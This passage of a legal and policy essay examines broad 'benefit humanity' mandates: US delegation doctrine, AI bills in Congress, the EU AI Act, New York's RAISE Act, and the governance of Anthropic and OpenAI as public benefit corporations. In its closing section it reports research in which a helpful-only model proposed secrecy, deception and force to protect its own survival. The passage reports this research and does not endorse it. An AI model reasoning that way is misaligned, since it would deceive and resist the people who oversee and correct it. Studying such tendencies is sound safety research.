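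| Factors | Likelihood and severity of harm, test results, costs to users and researchers | Wages, materials and prices, in the 1922 tariff law |
| Degree | Measures no stricter and no weaker than the purpose needs | "Requisite", in the Clean Air Act |
| Powers | Order tests, security measures and incident reports; delay a release by up to 180 days | The 50 percent limit on tariff changes |
| Exclusions | No taxes, no price controls, no rules on the opinions a model may express | The ban on censorship in the Radio Act |
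| Procedure | Notice, a hearing, written findings and a right to appeal | The Tariff Commission's investigations; *American Power & Light* |

The purpose, subject and powers would probably be enough to satisfy the current majority, since together they state a policy and set boundaries. A list of factors alone would be much less likely to satisfy it, because without a stated purpose the agency would have to decide what it is weighing them for, which was Gorsuch's complaint about universal service. The express power to delay a release would also help with the major questions doctrine, because a court would not have to guess whether Congress intended it. Gorsuch might accept much of this statute, as the agency would mostly be finding facts about what a model can do, but he might object to letting it decide how strict its measures should be.

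The agency could hire private laboratories to test models, as long as it made the final decision. But if Congress let the largest developers write binding safety rules for their competitors, it would repeat the arrangement in the coal law that the Court struck down in 1936. If Congress protected the agency's leaders from dismissal, Kavanaugh might want it to give the agency tighter instructions.

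With these additions, "benefits humanity" adds almost nothing and could move to the preamble. The additions required substantive decisions. Under this purpose, the agency could not act against job losses, however severe, and Congress would have to defend that choice to people who lost their jobs. The 180-day limit would be too short for some dangers and needlessly long for others. The original sentence would have been much easier to pass, because members who disagreed about these decisions could still have voted for it.

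The intelligible-principle test applies only to Congress. State constitutions govern delegation by state legislatures, and the test does not cover a company that writes a charter for its directors or instructions for its AI model. A developer may lawfully tell a model to benefit humanity and say nothing more. In 1941, the Supreme Court asked whether a wage law's standards were clear enough for courts and the public to tell if the agency had followed them. A developer's drafters could still ask the same question about their instructions.

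## Statutes that would put open-ended duties on AI developers

Legislators have written open-ended duties for AI companies, though none as general as "ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity". The bill closest to the FCC model died in Congress. The European Union has a broad duty in force, New York wrote one but removed it before it took effect, and a bill now before Congress would go further than any of them.

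### A commission for digital platforms

Senator Michael Bennet of Colorado first proposed a Federal Digital Platform Commission in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and reintroduced the bill a year later with AI in mind. The *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* copies the broadcasting phrase word for word. The commission would regulate platforms "consistent with the public interest, convenience, and necessity" to promote seven goals, including that their algorithmic processes be "fair, transparent, and safe". Platforms include services that offer "content primarily generated by algorithmic processes", which would probably cover a chatbot. An opinion piece in The Hill about the 2022 version called the return of the public interest principle long overdue.

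Five commissioners would decide what the phrase required. They could write rules themselves after public comment, or start with a Code Council. The council would have 18 members: six from the platforms, six from public interest groups and universities, and six technical experts. It would have between 180 and 360 days to vote on a proposed code. The commission would then take comments, adopt, change or reject the code, and publish its reasons. A platform that knowingly broke the law would owe civil penalties of up to 15 percent of its previous year's global revenue. Anyone harmed by a decision could appeal to a federal appeals court, which would apply the usual tests of the Administrative Procedure Act. People could complain to the commission even if they had suffered no damage, whereas WLBT's viewers had to go to court for the right to be heard.

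The bill would not have created a licensing system, although the word "licensee" appears once, apparently left over from the Communications Act. The closest equivalent is the merger section, which would have let federal antitrust officials reject a purchase by one of the largest platforms because it conflicted with the commission's seven goals, even if the purchase broke no antitrust law. A platform that wanted to buy a rival would have had much the same reason to please the commission as a company buying television stations has to please the FCC.

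The bill expired with that Congress in January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists it as defunct in its entry *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023*.

### From "systemic risk" to a filed report

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. These developers must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". The Act defines systemic risk to include foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights "or the society as a whole". That wording is nearly as broad as "public interest", and someone could argue that it covers mass unemployment or political polarization.

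But the Act also provides for codes of practice, which identify types of systemic risk and set out how to manage them. Independent experts wrote the first code, and the European Commission's AI Office published it on July 10, 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025). Three weeks later the Commission found that the code "adequately covers" the duties in Article 55, as CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

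Suppose a developer has trained a model that is unusually good at biology. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the developer only to assess and mitigate risks. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice names four risks that every signatory has to examine: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For weapons, the developer has to define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that its model has not reached. A tier might begin where a model could guide a novice through making a known pathogen. The developer then tests the model, adds safeguards if the results are worrying, and goes ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, with a margin for error.

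The developer sets out the tiers in a document called a framework and sends it to the AI Office. When the developer releases the model, it also files a model report that describes the tests and safeguards and explains why it considers the risk acceptable. It may file this report up to 15 business days late if it is acting in good faith and sends an interim report on time.

The AI Office therefore gets specific claims that it can check, but the developer sets the threshold, whereas in 1973 the FCC set the 10 percent threshold for non-entertainment programs. Letting developers choose thresholds makes sense where they know far more than the regulator, but it also lets them set lenient ones. The AI Office can still object, because following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

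The duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to demand information, inspect models and order recalls since August 2, 2026, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

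### New York removes a prohibition

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. It barred large developers from releasing a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced, if this would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The bill defined critical harm fairly precisely, as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused either through weapons such as pathogens or by a model acting largely on its own in ways that would be criminal for a person. But it left "unreasonable" open and gave no agency the job of defining it beforehand. The attorney general would have interpreted the word first, when deciding whether to sue, and a court would have interpreted it after that. Penalties ran up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

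Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on changes to it. She signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment removed the prohibition and a requirement for an annual independent audit.

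The remaining duties mostly concern disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk and review it at least once a year, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. They must report serious safety incidents. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another agreed schedule, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations, but private citizens cannot sue under the act.

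The amended act still has open terms. A catastrophic risk now has to be "foreseeable" and "material". In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the lawyer Michael Borgia says these words let companies set aside risks they can plausibly call immaterial or unforeseeable. A developer in doubt had a reason to hold a model back under the original clause, because the attorney general might later disagree with its judgment. Now it can record its judgment and release the model, and the state will mainly check that it was honest and kept its promises. The FCC treated stations similarly in the 1970s, when owners who had tried in good faith kept their licenses despite large shortfalls.

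Suppose a developer's tests show that a model gives substantial help with making a pathogen, and the developer publishes that result accurately but releases the model anyway. The original act would have let the attorney general argue that the release was illegal. Under the amended act, the release is a violation only if the developer's own framework prohibited it.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. According to Stan (2026), *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill would permanently ban any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial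 Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

The definition had already changed once. Three weeks earlier, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the coming bill, had proposed banning systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The later wording still leaves much open, including which tasks count and whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) responded to the September 3 announcement. He wants an AI agency and would consider a temporary pause, but he thought a permanent ban went too far.

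The bill also forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six such characteristics, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), including the ability to automate AI research and development or "greatly accelerate" it. The sponsors had said in a press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so by their own account the bill would ban models already in use. Reason considers this a serious flaw, but sponsors who want to stop the leading developers may not.

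The main interpreters would be the department, which would write the rules and grant charters, and prosecutors and juries, who would decide who had committed a crime. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, including for reckless violations, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". A company denied a charter could ordinarily seek review under the Administrative Procedure Act, and a criminal defendant would have a trial and an appeal.

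Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first. Casar said on a podcast in November that he wants a "skinny bill" in the next Congress that would cover only AI that designs better AI.

### Fair notice

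The intelligible-principle test concerns the instructions Congress gives an agency. A company facing a penalty may instead object that nobody told it what was illegal. Under the Constitution's due process clauses, a law is void for vagueness if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if officials can enforce it as they like. Montana's "reasonable and proper" speed limit failed a similar test under the state's constitution.

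The Supreme Court tolerates more vagueness in business regulation. *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) concerned a town near Chicago that required shops to get a license before selling items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". The Court rejected a shop's challenge, explaining that businesses can study a law in advance and may be able to ask officials what it means. Courts also allow more vagueness where the penalties are civil, and a requirement that the offender acted knowingly can reduce a law's vagueness. They are strictest with laws that threaten free speech.

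By those standards, the Bennet bill would have been fairly safe. Its broad phrase was an instruction to the commission, so a platform would usually have faced a penalty for breaking a published rule, and only if it did so knowingly. New York's original clause was riskier because it bound developers directly and gave them no regulator to consult. But it was civil, and juries routinely apply the word "unreasonable" in negligence cases, so it would probably have survived. The US Constitution doesn't govern the EU duty, but European courts have a related principle of legal certainty, which the Code helps satisfy.

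The Sanders-Casar bill is the most open to a vagueness challenge because people could go to prison for violating it. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes with a "serious potential risk" of injury, because judges had to imagine an ordinary version of the crime and estimate how dangerous it was. The Court added that laws applying a phrase like "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did are generally valid. The bill's phrase "could lead to" superintelligence looks more like the one that failed, because a jury would have to imagine how a trait might develop in later systems. Prosecutors would have a stronger case with some of the listed traits, such as getting around restrictions to hack into computers, because they could show a model doing it.

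Fair notice limits agencies as well as legislatures. In 2012, the FCC could not punish Fox for broadcasts that aired before it changed its policy. Similarly, an AI regulator that tightened its reading of "unreasonable risk" could not fine a developer for a model released under the old reading. This protection is weaker when the regulator controls a license. In 1928, the FRC closed stations before publishing its principles, and the courts did not treat losing a license as a punishment.

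### Licenses and penalties

A regulator that relies on penalties has to discover a violation and be ready to prove it in court, and the company carries on in the meantime. Under a licensing requirement, the company has to apply and persuade the regulator, so the regulator's delay or inaction usually hurts the company.

| Regime | If the regulator does nothing | The most a company can lose |
|---|---|---|
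| Broadcast licensing | A new station stays off the air; an existing one continues while its renewal is pending | Its frequency |
| Bennet bill | The platform carries on | 15 percent of a year's global revenue, in civil penalties |
| EU AI Act | The developer files its report and can release the model | A fine of 3 percent of turnover (or €15 million, if higher) and withdrawal of the model |
| Amended RAISE Act | The developer publishes its documents and can release the model | $3 million for a repeat violation |
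| Sanders-Casar bill | The pause continues | The company itself; individuals can go to prison |

The pause in the last row lasts until the department is fully staffed, so a president could prolong it by not nominating anyone, and the Senate could do so by not confirming nominees. The sponsors may not have intended to give the government this power. Two of the FCC's five seats were empty during the ABC review.

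Licensing also lets a regulator get its way without issuing a formal decision, as the FCC did with its letters to stations in the 1970s and seems to have done with ABC in 2026. A company that faces only a capped fine can calculate what defiance would cost and fight the case if it thinks the regulator is wrong.

The FCC had this power over broadcasters because they needed frequencies, and there were too few for everyone who wanted one. The Supreme Court also relied on scarcity to reject First Amendment objections in both *NBC* and *Red Lion*. AI models do not interfere with each other the way stations on the same frequency do. The government does not need to choose between OpenAI and Anthropic, so it could not defend refusing to approve a model on the ground that another developer would serve the public better. It would have to show that the model was dangerous, much as drug regulators refuse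 an unsafe medicine.

### Computing power and release permits

Computing power is the closest substitute for a frequency. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips that few companies can make, in data centers that are hard to hide. The government could require a permit for very large training runs or make data centers check that their customers have one. In March 2026, Sanders proposed a cruder version, a bill that would stop construction of new data centers until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI (U.S. Congress, 2026).

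Controlling computing power, however, would give the government less leverage over developers than controlling frequencies gives it over broadcasters. A station needs its frequency every day, but a developer that has trained a model can run a copy on a small fraction of the chips used to train it. If the developer publishes the model's numerical weights, other people can run it too, including in countries where the permit does not apply. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing, so a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of dangerous models. Companies' chips, unlike the airwaves, are private property, so the government would have to justify restricting their use.

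Requiring a permit for each model release might give a regulator more leverage than the FCC ever had. Television stations now apply for renewal every eight years, but the leading AI developers release new models every few months, so they would nearly always have an application pending. Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill comes close to requiring such permits. It would require developers of advanced systems to submit to federal testing and would fine those that refused at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

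A release permit does not cover internal use. Developers use their most capable models internally before selling them, and a model that is helping to design its successor may never need a permit. The amended RAISE Act covers internal use through the quarterly summaries, but the state cannot refuse permission based on them.

### Broad duties or narrow ones

The main argument for broad duties is that technology changes faster than Congress can legislate. In his one-page summary of the first bill, *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2022*, Bennet (2022) complained that Congress kept offering "narrow, reactive solutions after problems have arisen". He told Axios (2023) that technology was "moving quicker than Congress could ever hope to keep up with". For example, the training-compute threshold of 10^25 operations, used in both a 2024 EU law and the Sanders-Casar bill, will mean less as training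 methods improve. A duty to prevent catastrophic harm will not become outdated in the same way.

A broad goal helps an agency only with subjects it has power over. Bennet's first bill already required the commission to serve the public interest, but a year later he changed the definition of a platform to make clear that it covered AI.

Narrow duties are easier to follow, since a developer can tell whether it has filed a report on time. They are also harder for a hostile official to abuse. An official who wanted to punish a developer for a chatbot's political answers would find little in the amended RAISE Act to justify it, but could justify it under a duty to keep algorithms "fair" or to protect "society as a whole". The ABC review makes this a realistic concern. But narrow duties can miss the most important case, such as a dangerous model that has been accurately described, which New York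 can no longer stop.

A broad duty seems most useful for telling developers which harms to look for, because nobody can list every danger in advance. It is most dangerous when officials use it to decide who may operate. By that standard, the EU has the best design of the four, because it published an explanation of its broad duty before it could fine anyone, and developers can release models without an official's prior approval. Its main weakness is that developers set their own risk tiers, so the design depends heavily on whether the AI Office has staff who know enough to object. New York could restore its prohibition and have the new office define "unreasonable" by rule before the attorney general could sue. That would meet most of the objections about fair notice, and the prohibition's limit to mass casualties or $1 billion in damage would leave officials little room to use it politically.

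## Public benefit charters at Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted mandates much broader than those in any of the four laws. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives OpenAI's mission as "ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Congress probably could not give an agency that mission as its only instruction, but a company may adopt it, and the company's directors then decide what it requires.

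Both companies are public benefit corporations (PBCs) registered in Delaware, so Delaware law supplies much of the structure around their missions.

### What Delaware law asks of directors

A company becomes a PBC by naming "one or more specific public benefits" in its charter, under section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter. Almost any good effect on people other than shareholders qualifies, whether artistic, medical, religious or technological, and so does reducing a bad effect. No official checks that the benefit is specific. In its first charter, from 2021, Anthropic promised to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Willison (2026) found that later versions instead use "for the long term benefit of humanity". Under the new wording, directors must consider the distant future, but they still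 have to decide how much harm to people today is acceptable for its sake.

Section 365 requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter, but it doesn't assign a weight to each. Suppose a new model would bring in billions of dollars and speed up drug research, but would also help criminals break into hospital computers. The directors could release the model, restrict it or shelve it, and defend any of these decisions about equally well under section 365.

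The same section protects whatever the directors decide, as long as they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Whether they were informed depends mostly on the procedure they followed. In 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court found that the directors of Trans Union, a railcar company, had not informed themselves when they approved its sale at a two-hour meeting without reading the agreement. Owning the company's stock does not by itself count as a conflict, which matters at Anthropic because chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei both sit on the board and each own about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

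Under section 366, the board must report to shareholders at least every two years on how well the company has promoted its benefit. The report must include the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment. The directors therefore assess the company against standards they choose. They don't have to publish the report or let outsiders check it unless the company's charter or bylaws require them to.

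### Who can sue

The public cannot sue to enforce the benefit. Under section 365, directors owe no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the public benefit, so a charter that names all of humanity as the beneficiary gives no one a right to sue on that basis. Only shareholders who own the minimum amount of stock set by section 367 can enforce the duty to balance.

Under section 367, shareholders of a company listed on a national exchange must own at least 2 percent of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, to sue. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market, November 19, 2026, so 2 percent would be $35 billion and the $2 million minimum applies. Shareholders can combine their holdings, so twenty people with $100,000 each would qualify. Under the general minimum of 2 percent, not even Dario Amodei could sue alone, because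 each co-founder owns about 1.4 percent of the company, going by Lichtenberg's figures.

Listing a company's shares thus lets far more shareholders sue. At an unlisted PBC, only the 2 percent test applies. When investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025, a plaintiff would have needed $10 billion of its stock, which ruled out almost everyone except the company's nonprofit parent, Microsoft and a few big investors.

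A shareholder would normally bring a derivative suit, which is a suit on the company's behalf. She would have to show that she already owned stock when the board made the decision, and either ask the board to bring the case itself or explain why the directors could not judge that request fairly. The harder part would be proving that the directors were uninformed, had a conflict of interest, or did something no sensible person would approve. If they read the safety test results, argued about them and released the model anyway, she would almost certainly lose, even if the judge would have held the model back. She would have a much better chance if the directors had never received the results.

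Even a stockholder who sued and won might get only an order telling the company to act differently, because Delaware lets companies shield directors from damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty. Under section 365, failing to balance the interests does not count as disloyalty unless the directors had a conflict of interest or the charter says otherwise.

A shareholder in a public benefit corporation whose board ignored safety altogether may have an easier case under general Delaware corporate law than under the public benefit statute. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, whose contaminated ice cream had killed three people, because the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Directors of any Delaware company can face such a claim. According to H2O, an online law casebook, ordinary derivative suits have no minimum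 holding, so one share could be enough.

Most people who buy shares want them to rise in value, and they could sue under section 367 on the grounds that the board gave too much weight to humanity's interests. The low dollar threshold also allows for other plaintiffs. For example, a charity worried about AI could buy $2 million of Anthropic stock and sue if the board made a decision the charity thought indefensible.

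### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic added a Long-Term Benefit Trust to the basic public benefit corporation structure. The trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company's success. It holds one share of a special class of stock that pays nothing but lets the trust elect directors. The four current trustees are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a physicist and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve.

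Before selling shares to the public, Anthropic told investors in an SEC filing, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" a majority of the board. Ortutay (2026) explains in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the trust has less power than this suggests. The trust directly fills three of the board's seven seats, and shareholders fill another three. The trust nominates the seventh director, but the board's nominating committee, which the company's founders are expected to control, must consent to that person's appointment or removal. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. Stock exchange rules usually require independent directors on such committees, but they exempt a company whose board one party controls. Anthropic qualifies for the exemption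 because of the trust's power over the board, so the trust's own power allowed the founders to gain a check on the trust.

*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the trust elected four of the seven directors by itself before the offering. The trust has therefore given up sole control of the deciding seat.

If the trustees wanted to stop a model's release and the founders disagreed, the trust could replace its three directors with people who would vote against the release, but it could not order the stop directly. Three other directors would probably side with the founders, whose own special share carries 50.1 percent of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of those three. The seventh director would then decide, and the trust could not remove that director without the committee's consent. Mowshowitz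 (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", which seems fair given who the trustees are, though they can hire technical advice.

The founders' special share and the power it carries disappear if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven remain in the company that holds it. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust may matter much more in twenty years than it does now. By then, none of its trustees will have been chosen by the founders, since trustees elect their own successors.

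Outside investors have very little say. Anthropic told buyers of its ordinary shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter", however they vote. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reported that the company also warned that voting shareholders may find it hard to replace directors and managers. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the duty to balance could lead some investors to pay less for the stock. Judging by the price, most investors do not seem to have been very worried. Either they expected no conflict between safety and profit, or they doubted the directors would choose safety if there was one.

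### OpenAI's foundation and two attorneys general

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which gave the public a representative that Anthropic's charter does not provide. Delaware's attorney general, who is elected only by the state's voters, represents the beneficiaries of its nonprofits. The Delaware Department of Justice pointed out that OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity".

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024 after news that OpenAI planned to become an ordinary PBC, free of the nonprofit's oversight. She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to change the plan. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a PBC that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls, as Fortune (2025) reported. Both attorneys general agreed not to object, on conditions that mostly appear in the California Attorney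 General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

The foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them. The PBC has the same mission as the foundation and can't change it without the foundation's written approval. A committee of the foundation's board can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the PBC's board meetings but cannot be one of its directors.

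One condition departs from the usual PBC duty by requiring OpenAI's directors to decide safety and security issues by the mission alone, ignoring the shareholders' financial interests and everyone else's. This removes the balancing that makes section 365 so hard to enforce. A director who votes to release a risky model because a competitor is about to take the company's customers has broken the rule, but this may be hard to prove unless she admits her reason. Most directors would instead argue that OpenAI can only benefit humanity by staying ahead, and the mission is broad enough to allow that argument. The directors must also decide what counts as a safety issue. Whether a model can help make a pathogen clearly does. Whether to make a chatbot so agreeable that lonely people talk to it all night could be a safety issue or a product decision, and on a product decision the directors may consider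 profit.

The other California conditions are more mundane and much easier to enforce, since a judge can easily tell, for example, whether a notice arrived on time. The PBC must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, which is more than Delaware law requires. Senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. The foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a change to the mission, and it must pay for any experts the attorney general hires to review the proposal. A San Francisco court settles disputes.

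California also protected its own interests. OpenAI promised to keep its headquarters in the state, and the 21-day notice requirement also covers a move elsewhere. The official representing humanity's interests is elected, and a successor might use the same meetings to complain about a chatbot's political answers.

The attorneys general won these conditions because some of OpenAI's investment depended on the restructuring, and either official could have gone to court to block it. They have less leverage now that the restructuring is complete. The foundation can also give up its controlling stock if its board decides to, and most of its directors sat on the PBC's board when the deal closed. OpenAI agreed that within a year at least two of the foundation's directors would not sit on the PBC's board.

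### Musk's lawsuit and xAI's departure

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated to it in its early years, sued in 2024, claiming that it had betrayed its charitable purpose. Former board members testified that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had misled them, but a federal jury ruled against Musk on May 18, 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The verdict left the restructuring in place and did not decide whether OpenAI's conduct benefits humanity. Probably no one except the two attorneys general could bring that question to court.

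Musk's company xAI began as a benefit corporation under a similar law in Nevada. By May 2024, about ten weeks after he first sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission, xAI had dropped the status. The public learned of this only in August 2025, when CNBC reported on the state's records.

A Delaware company can normally also stop being a public benefit corporation by amending its charter, with the approval of its board and a majority of the voting shares. Anthropic's founders have that majority, so unless the charter requires more, the main obstacle would be the board. OpenAI would need the foundation's approval and would have to notify California in advance, so it could not make the change as quietly as xAI did.

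### How much these charters bind

Critics doubt that such charters change a company's important decisions. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, told Ortutay that the real test comes when "the question of public benefit becomes costly". She also described a Silicon Valley "bubble" in which people sincerely believe their work is good for humanity. Such sincerity is a more serious problem than hypocrisy, because a director who thinks AI will cure cancer can regard nearly every faster release as a public benefit, and nobody can use the company's accounts to prove her wrong.

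Companies also depend on people who never committed to the mission. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that employees revolted, investors pressed for his return, and he was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board. They had complete authority on paper, but almost all of the staff threatened to move to Microsoft, and the directors would have been running a company with very few employees.

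The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes another critic, Weissman, who called the foundation's control of the new PBC "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit board's firing of Altman counts against this argument, but his reinstatement supports Weissman's conclusion.

Anthropic's trustees could face similar pressure. Mowshowitz puts the company's cash at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. It will have to earn or raise the difference, and directors who held back a major model would risk both revenue and investors' goodwill. Shareholders who can't vote the directors out can still sell, and employees who own stock would notice if the price fell.

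Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School count three for-profit companies that have given guardians of a mission the power to override investors. The earliest, Ben & Jerry's, kept an independent board to protect its social mission when Unilever bought it in 2000, and the board later sued Unilever. The other two are OpenAI, which had its crisis in 2023, and Anthropic. Fried argues that becoming a public benefit corporation did not solve OpenAI's underlying problem. At both Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, the guardians openly fought the people who ran or owned the business, though three companies are too few to show that this arrangement always fails.

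Defenders of the form claim, more modestly, that it protects directors who choose safety over profit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes PBC status as giving the company's board "legal latitude" to weigh other goals against financial returns. This latitude has some value, because directors of an ordinary for-profit company may not openly put a public-service goal ahead of shareholders' financial interests. A Delaware court ruled against the founders of Craigslist on that ground in 2010, after they adopted a takeover defense to preserve the site's public-service culture. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the sale of Twitter as another example. The directors of a PBC could have refused Musk's 2022 offer, but it was so high that, in Gadinis's view, Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they thought he was the wrong person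 to run the company.

Outside a sale, an ordinary board already has most of the freedom that PBC status gives directors. If it delays a dangerous model, a court will accept the argument that a disaster would ruin the company. PBC status helps when directors want to admit that the safe choice will cost shareholders money even in the long run. That could well happen with AI, since much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who own no shares. But the law equally protects a board that takes the risk. A director who wants to refuse probably has less to fear from a lawsuit than from losing her seat, so at Anthropic the rules on who elects the board matter more than section 365.

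### A board compared with the FCC

Like the FCC, these boards interpret a phrase that permits opposite policies. Much less surrounds them when they do it.

| | FCC | Anthropic's board | OpenAI's board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Published with each decision | A report to shareholders at least every two years | A public report at least every year |
| Record | Evidence and comments, mostly public | Board papers, which shareholders can inspect only for a proper purpose | The same, with regular briefings for California's attorney general |
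| Who can go to court | Anyone the decision injures | Shareholders with $2 million of stock | Shareholders with enough stock; attorneys general |
| Test in court | Whether the agency kept within the law and reasoned properly | Whether directors were informed and free of conflicts, and the decision was not absurd | The same, but only the mission counts on safety |
| Sanction | The court cancels the decision | A court order; the trust can replace three directors | A court order; the foundation can replace the whole board or halt a release |

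The most important difference may be that *Chenery* holds an agency to the reasons it gave at the time, while courts will usually uphold a board's decision if it had any sensible business purpose, even one the directors never mentioned. In 2023 OpenAI's directors gave one short explanation for firing Altman, and the law did not require more. An agency that offered so little would have lost in court. Saying so little probably hurt the directors, because employees deciding whom to support heard almost nothing from their side.

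Written reasons also build up a body of precedent. By the 1930s, a radio station could read the FRC's earlier decisions and see roughly what "public interest" meant for programs. Neither Anthropic's board nor OpenAI's publishes its decisions on what "the benefit of humanity" requires, so outsiders have only the phrase itself to go on in each new dispute.

Directors also judge their own company, whereas the FCC judged other people's stations. Directors chosen by a company's founders start out on its side, while critics of the FCC had to show that the industry had gradually won the agency over. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation are meant to correct this, but both work mostly by choosing directors, which is a slow way to influence an imminent release. Only OpenAI's safety committee can stop a particular model's release.

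A company could make its charter more binding without any new law. Section 366 lets a charter require the board to publish its report, produce it every year and have an outside body certify it. Section 365 lets a charter treat a failure to balance the three interests as disloyalty, which could make directors personally liable for damages. Few people would agree to serve on such a board, and those who did might hold back useful models out of fear. Requiring the board to publish its reasons whenever it approved a model over its safety staff's objections would have much smaller drawbacks. It would also give the trustees, the attorneys general and any shareholder with $2 million of stock a specific explanation to challenge.

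## AI models told to do what is best for humanity

Anthropic's directors must weigh humanity's benefit against other interests, and outsiders rarely see how they do it. Kundu, Bai and colleagues at the company gave AI models a similar mandate and published the results in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023). They trained models on a principle they sum up as "do what's best for humanity". They also trained models on specific principles, so we can compare a broad mandate with detailed ones on the same questions, which we can't do with broadcasting history.

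### One principle in place of many

The researchers had trained a model only to be helpful. When they asked what it would do to protect something essential to its survival, it suggested secrecy, deception and, if necessary, force. In response, they wrote four principles against each of five tendencies in a model: stating a desire for power, stating a desire for self-preservation, stating a desire to copy itself, favoring risk, and insisting on an identity of its own. They thought such statements could become dangerous once AI systems act on their own reasoning, though they did not claim that the models really wanted anything.

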